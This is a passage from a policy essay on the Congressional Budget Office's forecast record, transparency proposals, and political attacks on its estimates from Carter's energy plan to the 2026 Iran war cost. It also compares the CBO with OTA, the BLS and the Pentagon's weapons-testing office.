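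Forecasts with low average bias can still have large errors in particular years. *How Biased Are U.S. Government Forecasts of the Federal Debt?* (Ericsson 2017) examined one-year-ahead forecasts by CBO and the administration from 1984 to 2012. Standard tests found no bias, but a method that allows bias to change over time found large errors, especially when the economy was entering or leaving a recession, which is when Congress most needs a good forecast.

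All three studies concern forecasts of the economy or the budget, so they do not show whether CBO scores one party's bills more generously than the other's. Testing that would require many enacted bills from each party, with outcomes clear enough to compare. Such outcomes are rare, as the tax enforcement case shows.

In a University of Chicago business school survey of leading economists, a large majority nevertheless agreed that CBO had historically issued credible forecasts of both parties' proposals, given the legal limits on what it may assume. Their opinion is useful evidence of the forecasts' technical quality, but because they share the training and methods of CBO's staff, it is weak evidence of whether voters or members of Congress trust the office.

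### The "Show Your Work" bills

Some critics call CBO a black box and think outsiders should be able to rerun its estimates instead of relying on its reputation. Members of Congress have regularly introduced bills to require this since 2017. The latest House version, the *CBO Show Your Work Act*, had more than a dozen sponsors in January 2025.

The CBO Show Your Work Act would require CBO to publish every model it uses to estimate the effects of legislation. For each estimate, CBO would also have to release enough data, code and assumptions for outsiders to replicate the result. Where data are confidential, it would have to list all the variables and give descriptive statistics for them, according to LegiPlex's summary, *CBO Show Your Work Act*. The bill went to the House Budget Committee on the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025) records no later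 action. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027.

There is some evidence that releasing code helps. Smucker noted that the Yale Budget Lab, a research group, had used CBO's published model of taxes on capital to build an open model of its own, and he asked why CBO did not publish all its work this way. CBO answered that it wants others to be able to replicate its results and that some of its published code already allows this. But it said that many models depend on restricted data, and that preparing the rest for outside users takes analysts away from work Congress has requested. Rivlin had given the same answer in 2018, saying that "more transparency requires more staff." CBO suggested that Congress provide money specifically for transparency.

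The reply is persuasive about the bill as written, because most estimates concern minor bills and preparing each one for replication would lengthen a queue that is already growing. It is less persuasive about the few very large bills, where a mistake could involve hundreds of billions of dollars. A rule limited to those bills would take much less work, but it would also need to cover the Joint Committee on Taxation's part of the estimates.

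Pressure has made CBO somewhat more open without a law. The economics newsletter libertylensecon complained in *A Good Start* that CBO had posted only six models in its first five years on GitHub. At a hearing in November 2025, Swagel attributed the low number to the work of scoring that year's tax and spending law and promised more models in 2026. CBO published the ten models within about three months. National Taxpayers Union's *The CBO Show Your Work Act Would Enhance Transparency in Scorekeeping* also credits the office with moving the main uncertainties to the front page of its estimates. The group still wants a law so that these practices do not depend on who is director.

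### How critics use the published errors

Opponents use CBO's reviews against it. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) cited the 6 percent average error in revenue projections from 1983 to 2024 and argued that CBO had "repeatedly underestimated revenue" and so discouraged tax cuts. The 6 percent is a mean absolute error, which measures the size of the errors but not their direction, so it does not prove that CBO underestimated revenue. CBO's 2020 review found a slight tendency to overestimate revenue, but the projections for 2022, 2024 and 2025 were too low, which gives the complaint some recent support.

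Other critics have judged the same record more favourably. *Scoring the Score Keepers*, a report by OpenTheBooks, a group that campaigns for open government spending, called CBO's routine forecasts generally reliable and criticised only the office's estimates for a few major laws, including the Affordable Care Act.

Publishing its errors has probably helped CBO more than it has hurt it. Actual revenue and spending are public, so critics would find the errors anyway, and without CBO's reviews they could pick the worst years and leave out the rest. The reviews cover every year and show that other forecasters made similar errors. CBO has also posted the data and code behind its budget reviews, so anyone who suspects that it grades itself too kindly can rerun the calculations. The overall benefit remains a judgement, because nobody can know how CBO would have fared without publishing its errors.

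## Attacks on unwelcome estimates, from 1977 to 2026

Politicians object to CBO's work when an estimate threatens a bill they care about, and seldom because of the office's average error. They then search its record for reasons to dismiss the estimate. The first big test came when CBO was two years old and its director contradicted a president of her own party.

### Carter's energy plan, 1977

Jimmy Carter, a Democrat whose party controlled both chambers of Congress, proposed a national energy plan in the spring of 1977. He said it would cut American dependence on foreign oil by 4.5 million barrels a day by 1985. The Congressional Budget Office's *President Carter's energy proposals* put the saving at about 3.6 million barrels a day, a fifth less.

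Cahill writes in *The Congressional Budget Office*, a review of Joyce's history of the office, that the analysts expected smaller savings from converting power stations to coal and didn't believe truckers would use less petrol. They also thought most of the gain from better insulation would come even if Congress didn't pass Carter's tax credit for it.

In its formal statement on the plan, the Congressional Budget Office called the strategies "generally effective" and the administration's estimates "slightly optimistic". Rivlin was blunter at a briefing she held for reporters, an audacious step for congressional staff. She came closer to judging the policy than estimating its effects when she said that, for all Carter's talk of sacrifice and the moral equivalent of war, she saw neither in the plan.

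Rivlin later counted the energy analysis among those that had distressed political leaders, but she kept her job for another six years. Congress spent a good deal of time on CBO's analysis before eventually approving the energy plan. In 1975 Rivlin had accused Gerald Ford's Republican administration of overstating spending to justify cuts, so by 1977 CBO had publicly contradicted a president from each party. Joyce (2021), in *Testimony of Philip G. Joyce*, cited the dispute with Carter as an early case of CBO strengthening Congress against the president.

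Carter's welfare plan did worse that year, when CBO estimated that it would cost $17 billion, more than three times the White House's figure. The Los Angeles Times' *CBO Director Fiercely Adheres to Nonpartisan Course* (1994) credits the office with killing the plan "single-handedly", though Joyce generally resists such claims.

### The Clinton health plan, 1994

Bill Clinton's plan would have required most employers to pay at least 80 percent of the cost of their workers' health insurance. The money would have gone to new cooperatives called health alliances, which would have bought coverage from private insurers. CBO had to decide whether those payments belonged in the federal budget.

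The administration argued that the premiums should not count as federal receipts. Budget practice does not normally treat money that a regulation makes a company spend as a tax, and the White House said the insurance requirement worked the same way. Robert Reischauer, CBO's director, disagreed. He counted the premiums as federal receipts and the alliances as government bodies because the government would be compelling people and businesses to pay for a government programme.

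The premiums and subsidies would reach $513 billion a year by 2004, nearly 20 percent more than projected spending on Social Security. The classification by itself made little difference to the deficit, since the premiums would count as both receipts and spending. But Clinton had presented his plan as a partnership with the private sector, and CBO was describing it as a very large government programme.

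The administration had estimated that its health plan would reduce deficits by $58 billion from 1995 to 2000, while CBO estimated that it would increase them by $74 billion. Much of the gap came from subsidies to employers, which CBO expected to cost $25 billion a year more by 2000 than the administration did. CBO's *An Analysis of the Administration's Health Proposal* (1994) includes a section comparing the two sets of estimates and another on how much CBO's own results depended on the assumed level of premiums.

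Bill and Hillary Clinton had pressed the office to leave the premiums out of the budget, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Budget Office Sees Health Plan Widening Deficit*. When word of the decision spread, a White House aide complained about "a bunch of budget wonks". Reischauer was a Democrat who had advised Michael Dukakis's 1988 presidential campaign, and Democrats controlled the Congress that employed him. A friend said Reischauer believed strongly in health reform and felt torn.

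Reischauer told the House tax committee that he usually began by saying he was pleased to be there, but that this time he felt "a great sense of foreboding" about how people would use his words. Republicans used them immediately. Bob Dole had previously complained that CBO killed the Strategic Defense Initiative. Now Dole (1994), in *CBO Health Care Report*, congratulated Reischauer on an objective analysis and drew attention to a "government tax on employers".

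Clinton's plan never became law, but CBO's part in its failure is uncertain. A senior Clinton adviser told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the administration would not rewrite the plan in response to CBO, and Reischauer told senators that the shortfall could be closed. Joyce concedes that the classification gave opponents an argument against the plan, but he puts more blame on Clinton for insisting that Congress adopt a complete plan of his own instead of drafting one with him. Cahill finds this plausible but objects that Joyce's book leaves out the views of the people who would know, the members of Congress who used CBO's work.

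Reischauer left in early 1995, after Republicans had won both chambers. Their praise for his courage did not extend to keeping him.

### Republican leaders and the surplus, 1998

His successor, June O'Neill, was the choice of House Republican leaders, but a little over three years after she took office, they threatened CBO's funding. In June 1998 Speaker Newt Gingrich and the other leaders wrote to James Walsh, who chaired the House subcommittee that set CBO's budget. They called the office's projections "consistently wrong" and said its estimates had moved by $275 billion in two years. If CBO did not fix the problem, they wanted to review its structure and funding in that year's spending bill. Government Executive's *House GOP leaders blast budget projections* (1998) reports that the letter surprised O'Neill, who had met Gingrich the week before and thought they had begun a dialogue.

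The federal budget was moving into surplus faster than CBO had predicted. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *Spare the Forecaster* suggested that Gingrich wanted a larger projected surplus to support a large tax cut. It also pointed out that in 1995, when CBO's caution suited them, Republicans had shut down the government while insisting that Clinton use the office's figures.

Gingrich was right that CBO's projection was too low. The 1999 surplus was $126 billion, far more than the office had projected in early 1998. O'Neill (1998) told Congress in a letter that the 1999 surplus would probably be $20 billion to $30 billion higher than CBO had projected in March. She expected smaller increases in later years because the data did not consistently show a lasting improvement in the economy, even though growing increases would have pleased the Speaker.

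Congress left the office's structure alone. O'Neill departed in early 1999, at the end of her term.

O'Neill had also faced pressure from outside government. In 1996 CBO reported that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were keeping about a third of a federal subsidy meant to make home loans cheaper. Fannie Mae had powerful friends in Congress, and Rivlin later praised O'Neill for standing up to them.

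### Elmendorf and the health bills of 2009

Barack Obama's party had large majorities in Congress when it took up health reform, so it was hard to dismiss a warning from CBO as opposition politics. On 16 July 2009 CBO's director, Douglas Elmendorf, told the Senate Budget Committee that the bills lacked the fundamental changes needed to control federal health spending. He said the legislation "significantly expands the federal responsibility for health-care costs".

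Senators then asked Elmendorf what would control costs. He suggested taxing employer-provided health benefits, which Obama and the Democratic leaders opposed. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, joked that Elmendorf should run for Congress, as PBS News Hour's *CBO, Democrats Spar Over Cost of Health Care Reform Legislation* (2009) recounts. CBO's rule allows answers about what would work, but Reid had a point, because on television an answer that names one policy can sound like a recommendation.

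His testimony had an immediate effect. *Lawmakers Warned About Health Costs* (Montgomery and Murray, 2009) described an "insurrection" among House fiscal conservatives and said Senate negotiators were redoubling their efforts to find a plan that restrained spending.

Obama invited Elmendorf to the White House the following week. Republicans objected, and Mitch McConnell, their Senate leader, compared the invitation to calling the umpires up to the owner's box. A White House spokesman told Fox News that it was "unfortunate" if anyone thought the meeting inappropriate. CBO's figures were helping McConnell's side, so he needed them to look independent, and his objection also protected the office.

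Within days of the meeting, on Saturday 25 July, Elmendorf published another unwelcome estimate. The administration wanted an independent council to set Medicare payments, and CBO found that it would save just $2 billion over ten years. Peter Orszag, who had led CBO until the previous year and now ran Obama's budget office, replied on his blog the same day, in a post quoted in Roll Call's *Orszag Escalates Battle With CBO* (2009). He wrote that the council was meant to save money after the first decade, and that CBO normally described such long-term effects in words. He argued that CBO "seems to have overstepped" by putting a number on them without an analytical basis, and that its analysis could feed a perception that it exaggerates costs and underestimates savings.

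Democrats reworked the health law with CBO's estimates in mind before it passed in March 2010. It included a tax on expensive employer health plans and a board with stronger powers over Medicare payments. CBO estimated that the final package would reduce deficits by $143 billion over ten years, and Democrats who had complained about CBO in July quoted that figure constantly. Elmendorf won reappointment the following year with support from both parties.

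### Coverage losses in 2017

Republicans spent seven years promising to repeal the Affordable Care Act. When they held both chambers of Congress and the presidency, CBO estimated the effects of each version of their replacement.

| Bill | Date of estimate | More people uninsured in 2026 | Ten-year reduction in deficits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First House bill | 13 March 2017 | 24 million | $337 billion |
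| Bill the House passed | 24 May | 23 million | $119 billion |
| First Senate draft | 26 June | 22 million | $321 billion |
| Revised Senate draft | 20 July | 22 million | $420 billion |

All four bills reduced deficits, so CBO's budget figures helped them qualify for reconciliation. No point of order depended on the number of uninsured people, so the coverage estimates could hurt the bills only by changing people's opinions of them. They still hurt the bills more effectively than many scores that could trigger a point of order.

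CBO expected 14 million more people to be uninsured as early as 2018, mostly because the first House bill removed the penalty for going without insurance. Some people would drop coverage they had bought only to avoid the penalty, and others would leave as premiums rose. CBO expected later losses to come largely from Medicaid, as some states reversed or abandoned plans to expand it and the bill capped federal spending per person.

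The White House began attacking CBO before any of these figures existed. In early March Sean Spicer, Donald Trump's press secretary, said anyone looking to CBO for accuracy was "looking in the wrong place". An AP fact check concluded that he went too far. House leaders withdrew the first bill later that month for lack of votes. In May the House passed an amended version by 217 to 213 without waiting for CBO's estimate, which arrived almost three weeks later.

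CBO estimated that this version would make insurance markets unstable in states with about a sixth of the population. States could let insurers charge people according to their health, and sick people in those states might eventually be unable to buy full cover at any price. The House had voted before members could read this estimate.

A week after the estimate came out, Mick Mulvaney, Trump's budget director, suggested that CBO's day had "probably come and gone". He wanted to replace the single official figure with competing studies from the administration, conservative groups and liberal groups, which legislators would weigh. He told the Washington Examiner in *Mick Mulvaney* (2017) that voters could punish a law's supporters if it cost far more than they had said. Competing studies might work for a general debate, but a committee cannot comply with a spending ceiling unless someone decides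 which study counts.

Mulvaney also attacked Holly Harvey, who had led CBO's health division since 2009 and had worked in the health department under Clinton. He argued that someone who had scored Obama's law would be biased towards it when scoring its repeal. By that reasoning, no experienced analyst could estimate the effect of repealing a law. His technical criticism was better. He thought CBO greatly exaggerated how much the insurance requirement influenced people, and CBO later lowered its estimate of that effect.

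After the first Senate estimate in June, the White House said in a statement that CBO's analysis "must not be trusted blindly". Axios' *White House bashes CBO over health care score* reported that the estimate was increasing resistance among Republican senators. McConnell postponed the vote.

In July, Marc Short, who handled the White House's relations with Congress, attacked the baseline, saying that 7 million of the people in CBO's coverage estimate didn't exist. CBO had used an older projection of about 18 million people in the insurance marketplaces by 2018, far more than had signed up. This made the losses look too large, because a bill cannot take insurance away from people who would not have had it. Carroll (2017), in *CBO counted 7 million people who ‘don’t exist’*, rated Short's claim half true. The White House repeated the criticism in a video, and the Committee for Responsible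 Federal Budget, a budget watchdog, judged in *Is CBO's Math on the BCRA Wrong Because It Uses Faulty Numbers?* (2017) that the video lacked context.

CBO had used the March 2016 baseline after consulting the Budget Committees, because the budget resolution that opened the way for repeal was based on it. Republicans themselves had adopted that resolution. A second coverage estimate using newer enrolment figures would have been helpful, and might have greatly weakened Short's complaint.

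### Two votes on 26 July 2017

House Republicans brought the dispute to a vote through an annual spending bill. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania proposed cutting CBO's budget by 50.4 percent, which he said matched the agency's error in predicting enrolment under Obama's law. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *A Dangerous Effort to Undermine the Work of the Congressional Budget Office* estimated that this would reduce the budget from $48.5 million to $23 million. Morgan Griffith of Virginia, joined by Perry, Jim Jordan and Mark Meadows, proposed abolishing the Budget Analysis Division and its 89 jobs.

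Griffith relied on the Holman rule, which dates from 1876 and lets members use a spending bill to cut particular federal jobs or salaries. The House had dropped the rule in 1983, and Republicans restored it that January. Under his plan, described in Government Executive's *House Lawmakers to CBO Analysts* (2017), CBO would become an "aggregator" of predictions by outside groups across the political spectrum. Those groups choose what to study and often have a position on the bill, so one that wanted to shift the average would have good reason to publish an extreme estimate.

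All eight former directors, appointed under both parties, had already written to congressional leaders objecting to attacks on the office's integrity. Opposition inside the House probably mattered more. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Budget Committee and on the tax-writing committee opposed the amendments. Kevin Brady, the Republican who chaired the tax committee, wrote with his Democratic counterpart that Congress could not stay within its own budget limits without CBO's analysis. Diane Black, who chaired the Budget Committee, said Griffith's amendment was "not the best way" to get better analysis and offered hearings instead, according to The Hill's *CBO survives two House amendments targeting funding*.

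| Amendment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Perry: cut CBO's budget by about half | 107 | 314 |
| Griffith: abolish the Budget Analysis Division | 116 | 309 |

The totals come from House Democratic Cloakroom's *Wednesday, July 26, 2017* (2017). Griffith's amendment lost by a wide margin, but Republicans split almost evenly. UALR Public Radio reported that 120 Republicans and 189 Democrats voted against it, while all 116 votes in favour came from Republicans. Nearly half of the majority party's voting members were willing to remove about a third of CBO's staff. Hong (2017), in *They can’t even cut $15 million*, a conservative commentary, took the defeat as proof that Republicans were not serious about oversight.

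The repeal effort collapsed in the Senate the same week. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2017) shows that on 27 July senators split 50 to 50 on waiving budget rules for an amendment to help people on low incomes with premiums, short of the 60 votes needed. Early the next morning a much narrower repeal bill lost by 49 to 51. Three Republicans voted against it, and one more vote in favour would have let the vice president break a tie. Doubters could quote CBO's estimates, but the margin was so small that many things could have been decisive, including governors' opposition to Medicaid cuts.

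The hearings Black had promised took place in 2018 under a new chair, Steve Womack of Arkansas, who had voted against Griffith's amendment. Rivlin, who testified at the last one, credited the Budget Committees with protecting CBO from "partisan and special-interest threats". She also noticed that some of the members who criticised the office were eager to give it more work.

### Two scores for one bill, 2025

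The Republican majority of 2025 was better prepared. In May, before CBO had scored all of Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, House Republicans were circulating talking points against the office that Gingrich had drafted, 27 years after his letter about O'Neill. The bill would extend the 2017 income tax cuts, which were about to expire, add new tax cuts, and reduce spending on Medicaid and food aid. *Fox contributor Newt Gingrich organizes MAGA attacks against Congressional Budget Office*, published by Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, collected the campaign's attacks.

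The House passed the bill on 22 May by one vote. On 4 June CBO estimated that it would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years and leave 10.9 million more people without insurance in 2034. Democrats preferred to cite 16 million, which included about 5 million people who would lose coverage for other reasons, mainly because larger insurance subsidies were due to expire. CBO had supplied both numbers, and in its letter it separated the bill's effects from those other losses.

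Karoline Leavitt, Trump's press secretary, called the office partisan and pointed to its employees' political donations. Swagel, who signed the estimates, had served in a Republican administration. Donations are some evidence of employees' private views. To show bias in the work, a critic would need to find an assumption that CBO applied to only one party's bills, and Leavitt did not offer one.

Other Republicans argued that CBO had ignored the growth the tax cuts would produce. On 17 June the office published an estimate that included economic effects, which put the cost higher, at $2.8 trillion. CBO expected somewhat faster growth, but also higher interest rates, and the extra interest on the government's existing debt would outweigh the extra revenue from growth.

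Senate Republicans responded more effectively by changing the baseline used for the estimates. They wanted to make the expiring tax cuts permanent, which the Byrd rule had prevented in 2017. Senate Budget Committee chairman Lindsey Graham used his power over the official estimates to adopt a current-policy baseline, which made the extension appear to cost nothing.

CBO then published two estimates of the Senate bill on the same weekend in late June. The bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion against Graham's baseline, but increase them by $3.3 trillion against CBO's usual baseline. The choice of baseline accounted for the whole difference of roughly $3.8 trillion.

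Democrats challenged Graham's choice on the floor on 30 June and lost 53 to 47, on party lines. Republican leaders had avoided asking the Parliamentarian for a ruling, arguing that the law left the matter to Graham. The bill passed the next day when the vice president broke a 50–50 tie, the House agreed to it 218 to 214, and Trump signed it on 4 July. CBO later estimated the law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits and leave 10 million more people uninsured in 2034.

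There is a respectable case for a current-policy baseline. If everyone expects Congress to extend a tax cut, assuming it will expire makes the budget outlook seem healthier than it is. CBO's usual baseline already assumes some expiring spending programmes will continue. The problem in 2025 was that Congress had counted the original cuts as temporary in 2017 to keep down their cost, and now counted their extension as free. Under that combination, no estimate includes the cost of the later years.

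CBO still published the figure Graham had avoided, and newspapers reported it widely, but it could no longer support a point of order. Graham did not need to change the office's budget, staff or director to achieve this.

Administration officials who had spent the spring calling CBO unreliable quoted its June and August estimates for Trump's new tariffs as evidence that the tariffs would more than pay for the tax cuts. They said less about its finding that tariffs would raise prices and make the economy slightly smaller. On 4 June, the day it scored the House bill, CBO estimated that the tariffs would reduce deficits by $2.8 trillion over about a decade if they stayed in place. It raised the figure to $4.0 trillion in August, then cut it to $3.0 trillion in November, after the administration had lowered some tariffs and newer data had come in.

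### The cost of the Iran war, 2026

In 2026 CBO faced a different difficulty because it needed figures from the Pentagon. War with Iran began on 28 February. On 5 March Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, asked CBO to estimate the war's cost under several scenarios, including a longer war and one with ground troops. Boyle (2026) acknowledged that CBO would need the Pentagon's help, and complained that the Pentagon had declined to give CBO certain data in the past.

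The Pentagon put the cost at $25 billion on 29 April and $29 billion on 12 May, with little explanation. Ali, Stewart and Chiacu (2026) reported that it was unclear how officials had reached the second figure. In a letter that month, published by the Office of Senator Kaine, senators cited press reports that the real cost was closer to $40 billion or $50 billion once it included rebuilding damaged bases and replacing destroyed equipment.

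CBO's report, published on 15 September, put the direct cost of the war at about $38 billion from its start to 1 August. It estimated that continued fighting could cost $2 billion a month, according to CBS News' *Iran war could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates* (2026). At that rate from May onwards, the Pentagon's own total would have reached about $34 billion by August. CBO's figure was higher on this rough comparison, but not by enough to suggest that the Pentagon had hidden most of the cost.

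The office also examined the war's effects beyond the money already spent. It found that stocks of critical munitions were low and could take years to rebuild, according to Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026). ABC News' *Iran war costs $38 billion as CBO warns of higher inflation* (2026) led with the office's warning about rising prices.

CBO's report came more than six months after Boyle's request. The Senate Appropriations Committee held a hearing in July on the administration's request for extra war money, so senators questioned the defence secretary without CBO's estimate. The delay shows how much CBO depends on the agencies whose claims it is checking, though it doesn't by itself show that anyone obstructed the office, because a war is hard to cost while it is going on. The law entitles CBO to the agencies' data, but a department faces no penalty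 for replying slowly.

### What opponents tried, and what worked

CBO's opponents have used nearly every means available to them, with very uneven results.

| Method | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private lobbying before publication | The Clintons, 1994 | Reischauer published his decision anyway |
| Threat to funding and structure | Gingrich, 1998 | Congress left the structure alone |
| Vote to cut the budget or staff | Perry and Griffith, 2017 | Both amendments failed |
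| Resolution to dismiss the director | Cory Mills, 2026 | No vote by early December |
| Choosing someone else when a term ends | Elmendorf, 2015 | New director, same methods for most estimates |
| Voting before the estimate arrives | House health bill, May 2017 | Bill passed the House |
| Changing the baseline | Graham, 2025 | Bill became law with permanent tax cuts |

Neither chamber has ever dismissed a CBO director, and Congress has never abolished one of the office's divisions or handed its scoring work to outside groups. Majorities have succeeded instead by bypassing CBO. A majority that votes before CBO's estimate is ready or changes the baseline can pass its bill without fighting the Budget Committee members who want to keep the office.

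Public criticism is the easiest method and by far the most common. Some of it is insincere. In Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget*, Holtz-Eakin, a former director, discusses why members of Congress pretend to be angry at the office. A member who denounces a score on television may still want the same analysts to look at a draft soon afterwards.

CBO's survival has not guaranteed it influence over any given bill. Its estimates mattered most when a few members of the majority were undecided and the bill could still change, as in 2009 and in the Senate in 2017. In 2025 the majority was just as narrow, but enough of its members had decided to accept the deficit. Joyce (2025), in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act At 50*, lists both CBO's rise to become the main source of credible budget information and the use of reconciliation for major policy changes among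 the 1974 law's most significant results. In 2025 Congress used reconciliation to get past CBO's usual figures.

### Whether CBO softened its findings

An office can also survive by doing less to anger powerful people. CBO's directors have a reason to do this, because the Budget Committee chairs influence their reappointment and appropriators set the office's budget.

The published record is mostly evidence against the claim that politics shapes CBO's estimates. Directors Reischauer and Elmendorf each released estimates that damaged the main domestic policy of a president from their own party. In 2017, the estimate of how many more people would be uninsured under the Republican health care bill fell only from 24 million to 22 million over four months of attacks and four versions of the bill. CBO expected slightly more people to have insurance under the version the House passed than under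 the one before it. It also expected lower premiums, partly because policies would pay for a smaller share of health costs. In 2025, CBO cut its tariff estimate by $1 trillion even though the administration liked the higher one.

CBO's cooperation with Graham is more ambiguous. It produced a score on the baseline he wanted, which made his approach look official. But the law lets the Budget Committee choose the estimates used for points of order, and by refusing, CBO would have substituted its own judgement for that of the body it serves. It also published the usual score, which gave Graham's opponents the figures they needed to challenge his approach, though they lacked the votes to block it.

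Caution could more easily affect which subjects CBO studies. Rivlin decided at the start that the office would sometimes begin work on important subjects without waiting for orders, though it sensibly looked for a sponsor on the Budget Committees first. A study of a subject that no senior member wants examined may therefore never be written, and its absence would not draw attacks on the office.

The other weak point is the period when an estimate is still private, because pressure on an analyst then leaves no public trace. Comparing early drafts with final versions might reveal a pattern, but outsiders have no right to see the drafts because CBO is part of the legislative branch, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover.

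## Four other offices that came under political pressure

CBO's critics have never managed to close the office or dismiss its director. We can't tell from its history which features protected it, because it has had nearly all of them since 1975. Other federal offices had only some of those features. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and his defence secretary halved the staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. In November 2026 Trump nominated a White House budget official to run the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

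### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, two years before CBO, to explain what new technologies could do and what trouble they might cause. It had about 140 permanent staff in its last years. It produced about 750 studies in all, on subjects from nuclear waste to genetic testing.

On paper, OTA had better protection from party politics than CBO. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, split equally between the parties regardless of which held the majority. The board appointed the director for six years and could remove him. A party that controls both chambers can choose CBO's director alone, but it could not have chosen OTA's that way. Committee chairs requested studies, sometimes on behalf of the senior minority member, and the board decided which ones went ahead. The reports set out policy options without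 choosing among them.

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would save about $22 million a year and let them say they had shut an agency. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led an effort to save it, and in June 1995 the House voted to keep a smaller version. The Senate refused, and the final spending bill ended the office, which closed that September.

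Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so OTA still exists in law but has no money or staff. In 2019, House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart it, but the Senate did not agree. GAO, which had done some technology assessment since 2002, set up a larger science and technology team in 2019.

Slowness alone doesn't explain why Congress closed OTA in 1995, though people who remember the closure cite it as one of several reasons. A full study often took 18 months to two years, too long to be much use to a member who had to vote the next month. But OTA had worked at roughly that pace for two decades, under Republican and Democratic Senates.

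Cost is an even weaker explanation for OTA's closure. CBO's budget that year was about $23 million, almost the same as OTA's, but the new majority did not try to close it.

The suspicion that OTA leaned left deserves more weight. Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, was the first chair of its board, and its first director was a former Democratic congressman. In the 1980s OTA published several sceptical studies of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. In one of them, a 1984 paper, the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, concluded that a nearly perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base national policy on. Supporters of the programme took this as a political attack. However, CBO's cost figures had offended the same people, and the House vote to rescue OTA needed Republican support to pass because Republicans held the majority.

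The remaining explanation is that Congress could do its work without OTA. No rule of procedure depended on an OTA report, so a committee could ignore one, or never ask for one, without changing how its bill moved through the House and Senate.

The same Congress made itself more dependent on CBO. In March 1995, a few months before it ended OTA's funding, it passed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which required CBO to estimate the costs that bills approved by committees would impose on states, cities and companies. The act also let members object to a bill that arrived without the estimate, or that would impose more than $50 million a year in costs on states and local governments without paying for them. That winter, Republicans also insisted on using CBO's figures in the shutdown fight with President Clinton.

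This is good evidence that required use helped CBO, but the Congressional Research Service is a partial counterexample. No rule in either chamber depends on its reports, yet Congress kept it in 1995. The service answers questions from every member, often within days. OTA worked mainly for committees, and no rule depended on its studies either. Most of the chairs who had ordered those studies were Democrats who had just lost their posts, and many of the members elected in 1994 had never dealt with the office. Congress can evidently come to need an office because of its constant service, even if no rule requires its use.

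OTA's avoidance of recommendations may even have left it with few supporters in Congress. Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who wrote a history of OTA, argued that the office learned neutrality as a way to survive among legislators from both parties. But neutrality also gave few members a reason to spend effort defending it.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which Keith Hall ran before he became CBO's director, is the part of the Labor Department that measures employment, wages and prices. The president nominates its commissioner and the Senate confirms the choice. The term is four years, but the law lets the president end it early without giving a reason.

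The stronger protections cover the figures themselves. BLS announces its release dates well in advance, so nobody can hold back a bad report until after an election. A White House directive limits who may see the figures early and bars officials from commenting until shortly after release. Career staff compile the monthly jobs estimate, and former commissioners of both parties have said they saw it only when it was finished.

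On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Revisions are routine, because some employers answer the survey after the first deadline, but this one was unusually large. Trump said, without offering evidence, that the figures had been "rigged" to make him look bad, and he dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 to 8 in January 2024, with a yes vote from JD Vance, later Trump's vice president. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

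After McEntarfer's deputy, a career official, took over, the same staff kept reporting weak job numbers. In September they estimated that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August, and they revised June's small gain to a loss of 13,000. A few days later BLS announced that employment in March 2025 had probably been 911,000 lower than it had reported. The White House called the revision proof that the bureau was broken.

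The 911,000 figure came from an annual check in which BLS compares its survey with tax records that nearly all employers must file for unemployment insurance. Anyone who inflated the monthly figures would have to explain the gap when those records arrived, or corrupt the state agencies that collect them. This outside check probably protects the statistics better than any rule on the commissioner's appointment.

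Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had recently suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. Republican senators had doubts, and the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist on the BLS staff. The need for Senate confirmation seems to have made it harder to install a partisan successor, though it could not save McEntarfer. CBO has no equivalent protection, because the Senate does not vote on its director.

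Professional users kept relying on the figures. The Federal Reserve continued to cite them, though in December 2025 its chair, Jerome Powell, said they might be overstating job growth by about 60,000 a month. His concern was technical, since fewer employers answer the survey than before the pandemic and it is difficult to estimate how many businesses have opened or closed. The effect on the wider public is harder to judge. Trump had told his supporters that the old figures were false, and his opponents now had a reason to distrust any strong figure from a commissioner he picked, even an honest one.

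The government shutdown of October and November 2025 did more direct damage to the data than the dismissal. BLS could not survey households in October, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948. The September jobs report came out seven weeks late. BLS called staff back during the shutdown to finish only one report, on September's consumer prices, because the Social Security Administration needed it to set the next year's pension increase by a legal deadline.

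So requiring the use of a BLS statistic protected that statistic but not the commissioner, whom the president could fire alone and within hours. Removing CBO's director would take a majority vote in the House or the Senate, with members' votes on the record.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office in the Defense Department that checks whether weapons work when ordinary troops use them in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 because it distrusted the armed services' reports on their own equipment. The office's work is more like AI testing than budget estimating is, because it examines complicated products from private companies, often using secret data, for a government that may badly want them to pass.

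The law on the director's appointment repeats CBO's almost word for word. The president must choose someone "without regard to political affiliation and solely on the basis of fitness", and the Senate must confirm the choice. The director has no fixed term, and the president can remove the director at any time but has to tell both chambers why.

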